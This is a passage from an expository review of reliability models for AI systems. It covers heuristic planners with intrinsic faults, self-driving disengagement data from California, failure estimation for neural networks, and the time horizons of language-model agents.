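The same repair makes the program about seven times as reliable in one clinic but one-fifth as reliable in the general clinic, so no single value of Musa's fault reduction factor could describe it in both.

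## Models rebuilt for heuristic AI programs

Rushby had advised engineers to develop new models if the existing ones did not fit AI programs. Two years later, Farokh Bastani and Ing-Ray Chen, computer scientists at the University of Houston, proposed one. *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* (Bastani and Chen, 1990) argued that reliability models had to allow for four features of such programs. A program can fail because of the limits of its method, even if its code has no bugs. Its output may be partly right. More computing may improve an answer but also delays it. Both removing bugs and expanding the program's knowledge base can increase its reliability.

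A limit of a program's method has been called an intrinsic fault. For example, a planning program may rely on a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually gives a good answer quickly. When the heuristic leads to a bad plan, the code has done what its programmers intended, so debugging will not help.

### A failure rate with a floor

Bastani and Chen adapted the logarithmic model of Musa and Okumoto to include intrinsic faults. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, set out a later version of the model in full. It counts missions instead of hours, where a mission is one request that the system must plan for and carry out. After i missions of testing and repair, the probability that a bug causes a failure on the next mission is

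λ₁(i) = λ₀ / (λ₀θi + 1)

This is the logarithmic model's formula with missions in place of execution time. Intrinsic faults add a constant probability, which testing does not reduce.

Suppose λ₀ is 0.1, θ is 0.05 and intrinsic faults cause failures on 0.5% of missions. The last two columns give the chance of completing 100 missions without a failure if programmers stop changing the program at that point.

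| Missions tested | Bug failures per mission | All failures per mission | 100 missions, bugs only | 100 missions, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0167 | 0.0217 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0070 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0052 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The figure in the last column cannot exceed exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, however long testing continues. A manager who used the ordinary logarithmic model would expect it to approach 1.

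Models for ordinary software can also have a constant floor. Tian (2018), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, lists one whose failure rate falls geometrically towards a constant. Bastani and Chen attributed the floor in AI programs to the heuristic method, and the 1995 model estimates it separately by having testers sort failures into those caused by bugs and those caused by the method. If testers mistakenly blame a rare bug on the heuristic, nobody will look for it, and it will become part of the floor. The floor is permanent only for a given method, since developers can replace a poor heuristic with a better one.

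### Three ways for a plan to fail

The 1995 model divides software failures into three kinds. Coding failures come from bugs. Heuristic failures are bad plans that the program produces even when it has time to finish its search. Deadline violations occur when planning and carrying out the plan take longer than the mission allows. A faster computer reduces deadline violations but leaves heuristic failures unchanged, because the program still chooses the same plan.

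Chen and colleagues counted missions because each one is a separate problem with its own deadline. They assumed that the software runs to completion on each mission and either fails or does not, as in the input-domain model. If the probabilities of the three kinds of failure are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ per mission, and the failures are independent, the probability of N missions without any of them is

R(N) = (1 − λ₁)ᴺ (1 − λ₂)ᴺ (1 − λ₃)ᴺ ≈ exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)N)

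The approximation holds when the probabilities are small. In use, nobody is repairing bugs, so λ₁ is constant too.

Bastani and Chen (1993), in *The reliability of embedded AI systems*, noted that their general model simplifies for stand-alone expert systems and game-playing programs. For rule-based systems with deadlines, Chen and Tsao (1995), in *A reliability model for real-time rule-based expert systems*, estimated response time from the cycle in which the system matches rules to the situation, selects one and acts on it. They simulated how many cycles a decision needs, then calculated the distribution of response times for each number of cycles.

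### Plans that are partly wrong

The formula for R(N) counts every heuristic failure as fatal, which is too strict for a system that can tolerate an occasional poor plan. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each heuristic failure a level from 0 (harmless) to 1 (definite failure). The levels add up across missions, and the system fails when their total exceeds a limit, X_L. In one of their examples, a planned route has several segments, and small errors that are tolerable individually can add up to an unacceptable path.

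To find the reliability under this rule, take each possible number of heuristic failures, n, and multiply its probability by the chance that n levels stay within the limit. Then add the results and multiply by the chance of no coding failure or deadline violation:

R(N) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₃)N) × Σₙ [exp(−λ₂N)(λ₂N)ⁿ / n!] × G⁽ⁿ⁾(X_L)

The term in square brackets is the Poisson probability of exactly n heuristic failures. G is the distribution of levels, and G⁽ⁿ⁾(X_L) is the probability that n levels drawn independently from it add up to at most X_L. With no failures the total is zero, so G⁽⁰⁾(X_L) is 1.

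For example, suppose a program has a heuristic failure on 12% of missions, each with level 0.3, and the limit is 1. Three failures add up to 0.9 and a fourth brings the total to 1.2, so the system survives as long as it has no more than three. Ignoring bugs and deadlines, its reliability is as follows:

| Missions | Every heuristic failure is fatal | Levels add up to a limit of 1 | Only a level above 0.5 is fatal |
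|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 1 |

The program and its plans are the same in every column. Bastani, Chen and Tsao (1994) compared several such rules in *Reliability of systems with fuzzy-failure criterion* and concluded that reliability depends significantly on which one the designer chooses. Grading avoids an arbitrary line between success and failure for each plan, but someone still has to decide how much accumulated error is too much.

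### Estimating the rates

Testers run the system on simulated missions that resemble those it will meet in use, and record which missions failed and why. For coding failures they fix each bug, and maximum likelihood gives λ₀ and θ numerically. The intrinsic rates are simpler because they are constant. If the last of r heuristic failures happened on mission N_r, the estimate is

λ₂ = r / N_r

In the paper's example, heuristic failures occur on missions 2, 8 and 25, so the estimate is 3/25, or 0.12 per mission. The chance of ten missions without a heuristic failure is then 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28. (The exponential approximation gives 0.30, as in the table, because 0.12 is not very small.)

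Three failures are too few for a precise estimate. If testing stopped at the third failure, the 95% limits for the failure probability are roughly 0.025 and 0.27, so the chance of ten missions without a failure could be between 0.04 and 0.77.

The estimator also ignores any missions after the last failure. In another of the paper's examples, a system fails on the second and fifth of ten test cases. The formula gives 2/5, although the system failed on only two of the ten. This hardly matters when there are hundreds of failures, but it can distort the estimate for a rare kind of failure.

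Chen and colleagues estimated the deadline rate, λ₃, in the same way. They suggested modeling the levels with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and used maximum likelihood to fit it to the levels recorded in testing.

### Planning time against the quality of the plan

Chen and Bastani (1991), in *Effect of artificial-intelligence planning-procedures on system reliability*, defined reliability for a single mission as the probability of finishing within the time limit without a software or hardware failure. They noted that when planning and action share one deadline, a search guaranteed to find the best plan might be less reliable than one without that guarantee.

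The 1995 paper tested two search algorithms on a vehicle that has to reach a moving target without being seen by radar. The first, A*, plans the whole route before the vehicle moves. It gives every partly explored route a score, g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost, and it always extends the route with the lowest score. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* finds the lowest-cost route, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

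In *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Korf (1987) introduced the second algorithm, Real-Time A* (RTA*), for programs that must act before they have found a complete solution. RTA* scores the neighbouring points, moves to the best one and repeats the process from there. It also records the second-best score for the point it has just left, in case it needs to return. In a second paper with the same title, Korf (1988) proved that RTA* always reaches the goal eventually on a finite map where the goal is reachable from every point. However, it may arrive after the deadline or take a poor route.

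Each simulated mission had 50 to 100 points on a map, three randomly placed radars and a two-minute deadline. The computer could process about 2,000 search steps a minute, and the vehicle travelled at 10,000 feet a minute. If A* needs 3,900 steps to plan a 1,000-foot route, planning takes 117 seconds. That leaves time to travel only 500 feet, so the mission fails. With a computer twice as fast, planning takes 58.5 seconds and the vehicle arrives with almost a minute to spare.

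Any route with a chance of radar detection counted as a heuristic failure, and the level of the failure was the chance of detection. Even A* had such failures, because some maps had no safe route. RTA* had more, because it did not look beyond the next point and its estimate of the remaining cost ignored radar. It could therefore move towards a radar without allowing for the danger ahead.

Chen and colleagues ran 10,000 missions with each algorithm and used the failures to estimate reliability over any number of missions. RTA* was more reliable up to about 2,600 missions, and A* was more reliable beyond that. Doubling the computer's speed improved both, but it helped A* more because A* missed more deadlines, so A* became the more reliable algorithm after about 2,500 missions.

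The curves cross because a single missed deadline causes failure, while radar risks cause failure only when they add up to 1. Missed deadlines therefore lower the reliability of A* steadily from the first mission. The sum of many small radar risks stays close to its average, so few systems running RTA* reach 1 early and most reach it at about the same time. As a result, the reliability of RTA* stays high for a long time and then drops sharply.

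This makes the crossing depend on a questionable rule. Chen and colleagues described a level as a measure of the probability that the mission fails. If a vehicle flies five missions with a 10% chance of detection on each, the levels add up to 0.5, and the vehicle counts as safe under the rule. But the chance that radar detects it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If any detection is fatal, radar detection adds another constant failure rate, and the reliability of each algorithm falls exponentially from 1. Two such curves never cross after the start, so the algorithm that is more reliable on one mission would be more reliable over any number of missions. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a different definition of failure could move the crossing, but they did not acknowledge that there might then be no crossing at all.

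The location of the crossing also depends on very few fatal failures. The reported reliability there is about 0.8, which requires a fatal failure rate no higher than −ln(0.8)/2,600, or 0.9 per 10,000 missions. That is about the lowest rate that a 10,000-mission test can detect, so one or two more missed deadlines could have moved the crossing a long way. The general result, that more thorough planning improves quality but misses more deadlines, does not depend on where the crossing falls.

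### When more computing lowers the chance of failure

In Musa's models, processor time only measures exposure, so a faster processor leaves the failure rate per input unchanged. For the route planner, processor time is also a resource that the program uses to improve its plan or saves for carrying it out, so doubling the processor's speed lowers the failure rate per mission. Measuring failures per mission instead of per hour therefore does not make the figure independent of the computer, although a similar change of unit did so for the diagnostic program in the two clinics.

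Korf tested RTA* on sliding-tile puzzles with different amounts of lookahead, which is how many moves ahead it searches before choosing one. More lookahead generally gave shorter solutions. On the 15-tile puzzle, looking 22 moves ahead gave solutions averaging 106 moves, twice the best possible average of 53. Chen and colleagues gave RTA* no lookahead, so they compared A* with the fastest and crudest version of RTA*. A version that used some of its spare time to look further ahead might have beaten both.

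But more lookahead does not help on every problem. In *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, Luštrek and Bulitko (2006) ran a related algorithm on 1,000 problems from commercial game maps, with lookahead from one to ten moves. In over 60% of the problems, at least one increase in lookahead made the path longer. A designer therefore has to measure how planning time affects failure rather than assume that more time always reduces it.

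Chen (1997), in *Effect of parallel planning on system reliability of real-time expert systems*, concluded that no single planning algorithm running on one processor could avoid every type of intrinsic fault, and proposed using several processors that plan in parallel. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which two language models run at once. One reasons at length about a frozen copy of a game, while the other must act before the game's next update and can read the first model's unfinished reasoning.

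The underlying trade-off remains. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a test called Gaia2, in which models scored lower on time-sensitive tasks at higher reasoning effort. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) proposes training agents under time pressure, in environments that start slow and gradually speed up.

### What the models still assume

The intrinsic failure rate, like any other failure rate, stays constant only while the mix of inputs stays the same. Chen and colleagues therefore had to assume that their randomly generated maps matched the missions the vehicle would face.

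They also assumed that failures are independent. But a map crowded with radars may both lengthen the search and leave no safe route, and successive missions may cross the same territory. If dangerous missions come in runs, the accumulated level varies more between vehicles, and some vehicles reach the limit much sooner than the formula predicts.

The levels are supposed to come from experts in the field, who grade each plan during testing. The route-planning experiment did not test this step, because the simulator could calculate the chance of detection exactly. No such calculation exists for most diagnoses and designs. In the example with a 12% failure rate, if a second expert graded each failure 0.2 instead of 0.3, the system could fail five times instead of three before reaching the limit. Reliability over 50 missions would rise from 0.15 to 0.45 with no change in the plans.

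Changes in knowledge are also still difficult to model. Bastani and Chen listed them in 1990 as a source of reliability growth, but the 1995 equations have no term for them. Korf's 1988 paper describes a version of RTA* that keeps what it learns about a map between trials, so its estimates gradually become exact. Its heuristic failures should become rarer with use even if nobody changes the code, so a constant λ₂ would be too pessimistic on a familiar map.

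Finally, Chen and colleagues never checked the simulated vehicle against real missions. They counted a hardware failure whenever the calculated chance of a breakdown on a mission exceeded 1 in 100,000, rather than simulating the breakdown itself. At their breakdown rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per minute, a 30-second journey would count as a failure, although a vehicle could expect to make about 67,000 such journeys before breaking down. They also did not run new simulations to see how many vehicles survived 2,600 missions, and their 10,000 missions per algorithm would have made only three complete sequences of that length. Field data remained scarce long afterwards. In 2021, Hong and colleagues described existing analysis of AI reliability data as sparse, partly because companies treat the data as sensitive.

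## Reliability estimates for driving systems and neural networks

Self-driving cars are an exception to the shortage of field data on AI failures. Since 2014, California has let companies test them on public roads with a person in the driver's seat, provided they report every disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves automated mode because its system gives a warning or the person decides to take over. From December 2017, the reports give the exact date of each disengagement and the miles each car drove in automated mode each month.

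### Disengagements in California

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) treats disengagements as failures and measures exposure in miles. It analyses two years of reports, up to November 2019, from four companies that had tested extensively.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
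|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 |

Miles are a better measure of exposure here than processor hours, because the computer in a waiting car can run for a long time without meeting anything new. For car i on day t, the failure intensity is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

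where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's rate of disengagements per 1,000 miles on that date. If λ₀ is 0.1 and a car drives 50 miles, the expected number of disengagements that day is 0.005.

In Musa's models, execution time measures both how much a program has run and how far repairs have progressed. Here miles measure only how much the cars have driven, and λ₀ changes with calendar time. That is reasonable if engineers update a whole fleet at once, since a car then improves with the date and not with its own mileage. The data are consistent with this. After allowing for mileage, the researchers found little sign that some cars in a fleet disengaged more often than others. But engineers don't make the same amount of progress every month, so calendar time is an imperfect measure of repair, as it was in the 1970s.

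The researchers fitted three growth curves to each company's record: the logarithmic model of Musa and Okumoto, a Weibull curve and a Gompertz curve, which allows the disengagement rate to rise before it falls. They also fitted a spline, a curve made of smooth pieces, with no fixed overall shape. According to the best-fitting growth curves, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 0.05, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05 and Pony.ai's from 10 to 0.1. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. The researchers concluded that the cars were becoming more reliable overall.

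The hundredfold improvement at Pony.ai is weakly supported. All of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars driving about ten miles a day, so a few events over very few miles produced the high starting rate.

Waymo's improvement is also less clear than it looks. The published parameters of its Gompertz curve imply a rate that starts at 0.076, rises to 0.094 after about eight months and then falls to 0.056. But the logarithmic model, in which the rate can never rise, fitted almost as well. The researchers compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The Gompertz curve scored 2,769.7, the logarithmic model 2,769.8 and the spline 2,756.2. The data therefore could not show whether Waymo's rate rose at first, but the spline's lower score suggests ups and downs that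 neither growth curve captured.

Hong returned to the same data five years later. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, added up each company's disengagements by month and assumed that the rate per mile changed by a constant percentage each month. They then checked whether the monthly counts varied more than a Poisson process allows. The variance was about twice the Poisson value for Waymo and three times for Pony.ai, so they widened the margins of error to match. Compounding their monthly estimates over 24 months gives these changes:

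| Company | Estimated change in rate over two years | Approximate 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −40% | −72% to +28% |
| Cruise | −82% | −90% to −69% |
| Pony.ai | −97% | −99.6% to −78% |
| Zoox | +21% | −59% to +257% |

Cruise and Pony.ai still show a clear improvement, but Waymo's could be due to chance. Zoox's rate looked flat in the earlier analysis, but its cars drove so few miles that the rate might have halved or tripled. The extra variation appears in the records of Waymo and Pony.ai, the two companies for which the spline fitted much better than any growth curve. Their rates probably did fluctuate, then, though Pan and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the routes, the makeup of the fleet or something else.

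### What a disengagement and a mile measure

Disengagements are a doubtful measure of failure because they depend on the test driver's judgement. Suppose a car creates a hazard 0.2 times per 1,000 miles. The driver takes over in 90% of these cases, and also takes over needlessly 0.1 times per 1,000 miles, so the company reports 0.28 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The company then asks its drivers to be less cautious. They now take over in 70% of the hazards and needlessly only 0.02 times per 1,000 miles, so the reported rate falls by 43%, to 0.16. The car appears to have improved, even though the rate of hazards that nobody stops has tripled, from 0.02 to 0.06 per 1,000 miles.

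Pan and colleagues called disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" for this reason. The measure is still popular, partly because responsibility for a collision is hard to establish. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), for example, uses the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability to work out how much testing a car needs.

The meaning of a mile depends on where the car drives it. If a car disengages 0.4 times per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.02 times on freeways, and drives 20% of its miles in the city, its overall rate is

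0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.096

Cutting the city share to 10% lowers the rate by 40%, to 0.058, with no change to the software. That fall is as large as Waymo's estimated improvement. The data that Hong, Min and colleagues used do not record speed or type of road, so nobody can correct for differences in driving conditions. These differences also make comparisons between companies risky. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, which may explain part of its high rate.

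Software updates cause a similar problem. The bound from a failure-free test applies only to an unchanged program, so miles driven with last year's software are weak evidence about this year's. A growth model can use the old miles, but only by assuming that successive versions improve along a smooth curve. An update that doubled the failure rate for a month would break that assumption, and the fitted curve would average out the increase.

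### How many miles a safety claim needs

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule for failure-free tests, a fleet must drive 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. The four companies in the California study drove a total of 4.3 million miles in two years, and at that pace 275 million miles would have taken them almost 130 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

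These figures assume that testers know nothing about the cars beforehand. In 2019 Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a Bayesian calculation that includes evidence gathered before the road tests. This can reduce the test mileage needed, but as Littlewood and Strigini showed for software in general, the prior evidence then has to be strong enough to support much of the reliability claim.

Simulation can supply test miles cheaply, but they are useful only if the simulator is realistic. *Statistical Perspectives*, a review of testing methods by Hong and colleagues, cites a 2020 study that repeated simulated driving tests on a track. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and of those that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. About one in 15 of the safe simulation results was therefore wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for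 finding faults, but it is too high to support a claim about events that happen once in 100 million miles.

Crashes are a more direct measure of harm than disengagements and much more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles of driving. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, fitted a Weibull growth curve to two years of Californian collisions involving two companies' cars. DR-AIR, their public repository of AI reliability data, includes both the collisions and the disengagements. The collision records identify the company but not the car, so researchers cannot check whether a few cars account for most of the crashes. Pan and colleagues warned against adding collisions to disengagements without weighting them by severity. Otherwise the many harmless takeovers would outweigh the few crashes.

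All these records end in November 2019 and cover cars with a person ready to take over. Their rates do not apply to later software or to cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

### When the inputs change but the software does not

A self-driving car recognizes objects with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, learned from examples. If the car moves to a city with different road signs, its failure rate can rise even if its weights stay the same. The new signs are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

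Hong and colleagues' model, which separates the environment's contribution from the system's, can describe such a shift. In symbols, the failure rate is

λ(t) = Σⱼ λⱼ(t) × pⱼ

where λⱼ(t) is the arrival rate of one kind of troublesome event, such as unfamiliar objects, poor sensor data or deliberate attacks, and pⱼ is the probability that such an event causes a failure. Hong and colleagues calculated this probability with a logistic function:

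pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + exp(sⱼ))

The score sⱼ is a weighted sum of measured properties of the system, such as its accuracy or robustness to noisy data. The function turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, an improvement that lowers the score from −3 to −4 reduces the probability of failure from 4.7% to 1.8%.

Suppose a car meets two unfamiliar objects per 1,000 miles and fails on 5% of them. Its camera also gets dirty once per 1,000 miles, which causes a failure 10% of the time. The car's failure rate is then 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.2 per 1,000 miles. In a new city it meets ten unfamiliar objects per 1,000 miles, and the rate rises to 0.6. If engineers then reduce the failure probability for unfamiliar objects to 1%, the rate returns to 0.2. A record of failures alone would show the rise and fall but not their causes, so a growth curve fitted to it would not reveal them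 either.

Moving to the new city may change both the failure probability and the arrival rate, because unfamiliar objects there may be stranger as well as more common. Engineers would then have to measure both again in each new place. Hong and colleagues also did not model how these events arrive, leaving that to future research, so the proposal is more a plan for collecting data than a tested forecasting method.

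A system that detects inputs unlike its training examples can lower its failure probability by slowing down or asking for help. Hong and colleagues demonstrated a detection method with a network trained on handwritten digits from 2 to 9. They recorded the values in the network's last internal layer, which summarize each image before it is labeled. For each new image, they measured how far these values were from the average for each digit. Images of 0 and 1, which were left out of training, were clearly further from every average than familiar digits were. However, a new digit is an easy case, and a car at speed has fewer safe options than a digit-reading program, which can decline to answer.

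### Estimating failures from an operational profile

Developers usually test a neural network on a set of labelled examples and report its accuracy. This method follows the input-domain model, so the result applies to real use only if the test inputs match the operational profile. They often don't, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of each category. A test set may contain as many ambulances as ordinary cars, although ordinary cars are far more common on the road.

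Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, built the profile into the estimate. They wanted to know the probability that a network misclassifies the next input, and obtained it by dividing all possible inputs into small cells:

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. (In this formula λ is a probability per input, not a rate over time.)

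They explained the method with a simple example in which each input is a point in a square and the network chooses between two labels. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose the size of the cells. If a cell is small enough, every point in it should have the same correct label. The closest points with different labels suggested a limit of 0.004013, so the researchers made the cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them.
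2. Estimate the operational profile. The researchers placed a small smooth bump over each point in the data and added the bumps up, which gave a high probability to cells where points were common and a low one elsewhere.
3. Estimate the failure probability in each cell. They drew random points from the cell, ran the network on them and counted the wrong answers.
4. Multiply each cell's failure probability by its share of the profile and add the results.

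Zhao and colleagues counted wrong answers within a cell by comparing each answer with the cell's correct label. A robustness test is similar, but it compares each answer with the network's answer to the original input, to check whether small changes to the input alter it. Zhao and colleagues used the correct label because a robust network can still be wrong. They gave the example of a network that calls every picture a dog, which is perfectly robust but useless.

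The method also combines the uncertainty in the two estimates. If Opᵢ and λᵢ are independent, the variance of their product is

E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] V[λᵢ]

where E is the mean of an estimate and V its variance. Suppose a network's failure probability is 0.001 on 99% of inputs, and the remaining 1% fall in a difficult cell where it is 0.2. The total is about 0.003. If the standard error is 0.005 for the difficult cell's share of the profile and 0.05 for its failure probability, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.0011 for the product, and a 95% upper bound of roughly 0.005 for the total. About three-quarters of that variance comes from not knowing how often users will supply difficult inputs, so more testing of the network would barely narrow the estimate.

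The independence assumption is only approximate, since the shares of all the cells must add up to 1. The lack of data in most cells is a more serious problem. When a cell contained no labelled points, Zhao and colleagues took the network's most common answer in that cell as the correct label. If the network gives the same wrong label to 90% of the inputs in such a cell and the correct label to the rest, the estimated failure probability is 10% instead of 90%. The researchers assumed that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, but nobody can check this in the cells without labelled data, where the assumption matters.

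Images make the problem much worse. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and dividing each into only two ranges gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells. Almost all of them would be empty, and no computer could list them. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated a prototype on simplified cases and named the number of cells and the shortage of labelled data as its main obstacles. They regarded both as general difficulties in judging the reliability of neural networks, not just faults of their method. The calculation is practical for a system with a few measured inputs, but for one that works from raw images, engineers need a way to group inputs by content, such as the weather or the type of road, and must accept that each group contains both easy and hard cases.

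Neuron coverage needs no cells or labels. A network consists of many small units called neurons, and a test covers a neuron if its input raises the neuron's output above a chosen level. The measure is modelled on structural coverage for ordinary code and is appealing for the same reason, since a neuron that no test has activated may contribute to behaviour that nobody has examined. It also has the same weakness as evidence of reliability, because it does not reflect how often users supply each kind of input. Tests could also activate every neuron but leave most combinations of active neurons untried, since even 1,000 neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

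### Retraining and growth models

In Musa's models, a failure leads programmers to a fault, and they remove it. When a network misclassifies a picture, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Developers instead add similar pictures to the training data and retrain the network, which can change many weights and alter its answers to pictures unrelated to the failure. If retraining corrects 200 of a network's 500 errors on a test set but causes 80 new ones, the total falls to 380. But as with the new rules for the diagnostic program, users may see more failures if the new errors are on common inputs.

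Pan and colleagues still treated retraining as a repair, provided that engineers record each version, test it afresh and compare its failure rate with the previous version's. This keeps the useful part of a growth model, the comparison of failure rates before and after a change, without assuming that each change removes about one fault.

Zakaria Faddi and colleagues fitted growth models to the retraining of a neural network, in an experiment that Zheng and colleagues included in DR-AIR. They first trained the network to sort small colour pictures into ten categories, until it reached about 70% accuracy. They then altered other pictures with two attack methods, which add noise chosen to make a network give the wrong answer, and mixed them with clean ones. They counted the pictures the network misclassified, retrained it on the mixture, and repeated the process over many rounds.

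They fitted a growth model that takes account of conditions in each round, such as the strength of the noise. After simplification, its formula for the expected number of failures by round t is

m(t) = ω × [1 − (1 − h₁)^g₁ × (1 − h₂)^g₂ × … × (1 − hₜ)^gₜ]

Here ω is the total number of failures that endless testing would produce, and hₛ is the chance that a failure not yet seen appears in round s under standard conditions. The exponent gₛ adjusts for the conditions in that round by measuring exposure, so a round with g = 2 counts as two ordinary rounds. If h is the same in every round and every g is 1, the formula becomes ω(1 − (1 − h)ᵗ), which is the basic model's curve counted in rounds instead of hours. With ω = 1,000 and h = 0.1, five ordinary rounds should produce about 410 failures, and five rounds with g = 2 about 651.

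The researchers fitted several versions to the first 90% of the rounds and used them to predict the remaining 10%. Two versions followed the cumulative count best. The test was undemanding because a cumulative count changes little over so short a period. With 30 rounds, the example Zheng and colleagues gave, the forecast covers only three.

It is also unclear what ω means for this network. A conventional program has a finite number of faults to repair, but an attacker can keep altering pictures indefinitely, and retraining may bring back errors that it had corrected, so the failure count may never level off. The network's accuracy first fell under attack and recovered only after retraining. The researchers used a separate regression to model the change in accuracy from round to round. The attacks were also far more severe than ordinary use, so the failure counts cannot show how often the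 network would fail when sorting people's photographs.

Growth models have another problem when one network's output is another's input, because errors in the first can cause errors in the second. Fenglian Pan and colleagues studied this in a driving simulator, and DR-AIR includes their data. Two parts of the car's software detected objects in parallel, and a third combined their results to locate the objects. The researchers introduced errors into the detectors in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, and recorded the errors that followed in each part. They modelled each part's error rate as its own baseline plus an amount triggered by recent errors in other parts. This model predicted the errors better than Poisson models that treated each part separately.

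The result is direct evidence that errors are not independent, at least in a simulation where the researchers had introduced the original errors. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) points out that the reliability growth models fitted to Californian disengagements do not account for one error causing others. A single missed pedestrian may produce a dozen errors within a second, which a Poisson model would treat as independent failures.

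In *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, Yim (2025) examined seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. One-parameter growth models fitted poorly, partly because developers kept adding defects as they removed others. A large network trained to forecast many kinds of time series predicted monthly totals 1.3% to 12.4% more accurately than the next best method, but no method was always best at predicting outages from individual causes.

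These results give little information about how often the models gave wrong answers. In the last three years of the data, Yim could assign only about 43% of outages to one of eight causes. Machine learning accounted for just 2.9% of all outages, compared with 18.6% for experiments and 11.3% for data. A service can therefore become more available while its answers get worse, or the other way round.

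Many published reports of AI failures include no measure of exposure. In 2021, Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 reports in a public database of AI incidents and judged that 72 concerned reliability, of which 29 involved deaths or injuries. Zheng and colleagues cautioned that the probability of an incident cannot be calculated from such reports, because nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported. News outlets are also more likely to cover a death than a harmless mistake, so 29 out of 72 is not the chance that an AI failure hurts someone.

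The Californian records are useful because they pair failures with miles. Pan and colleagues found no equivalent in DR-AIR for AI agents that use software tools. They suggested recording task-hours or tool calls as the measure of exposure, along with the software version and operating conditions, before fitting a growth model to an agent's failures.

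## Whether language-model agents fail at a constant rate over long tasks

AI agents are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Pan and colleagues suggested task-hours as one measure of agents' exposure, and the best-known data on agents already use a version of this measure. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured each task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human time, that rate alone would determine its chance of completing a task of any length.

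### Human time as the clock

METR pays specialists to attempt each task, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task, and a program scores every run. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths:

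S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and S(t) is the chance that the agent completes it. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a log-logistic curve.

Human time is very different from Musa's execution time. METR still counts a two-hour task as two hours when an agent finishes it in 20 minutes, and it finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Execution time also accumulates across runs, whereas METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Human time is therefore closer to measuring the size of a single demand. METR scores only the finished task, so its curve compares different tasks and does not follow an agent through any one of them.

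The human completion times used as the clock are also imprecise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR has no valid human time for 29% of tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. Success then falls exponentially with the length of the task:

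S(t) = exp(−λt) = 0.5^(t/h)

A constant failure rate makes the 50% time horizon a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to get every one right. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

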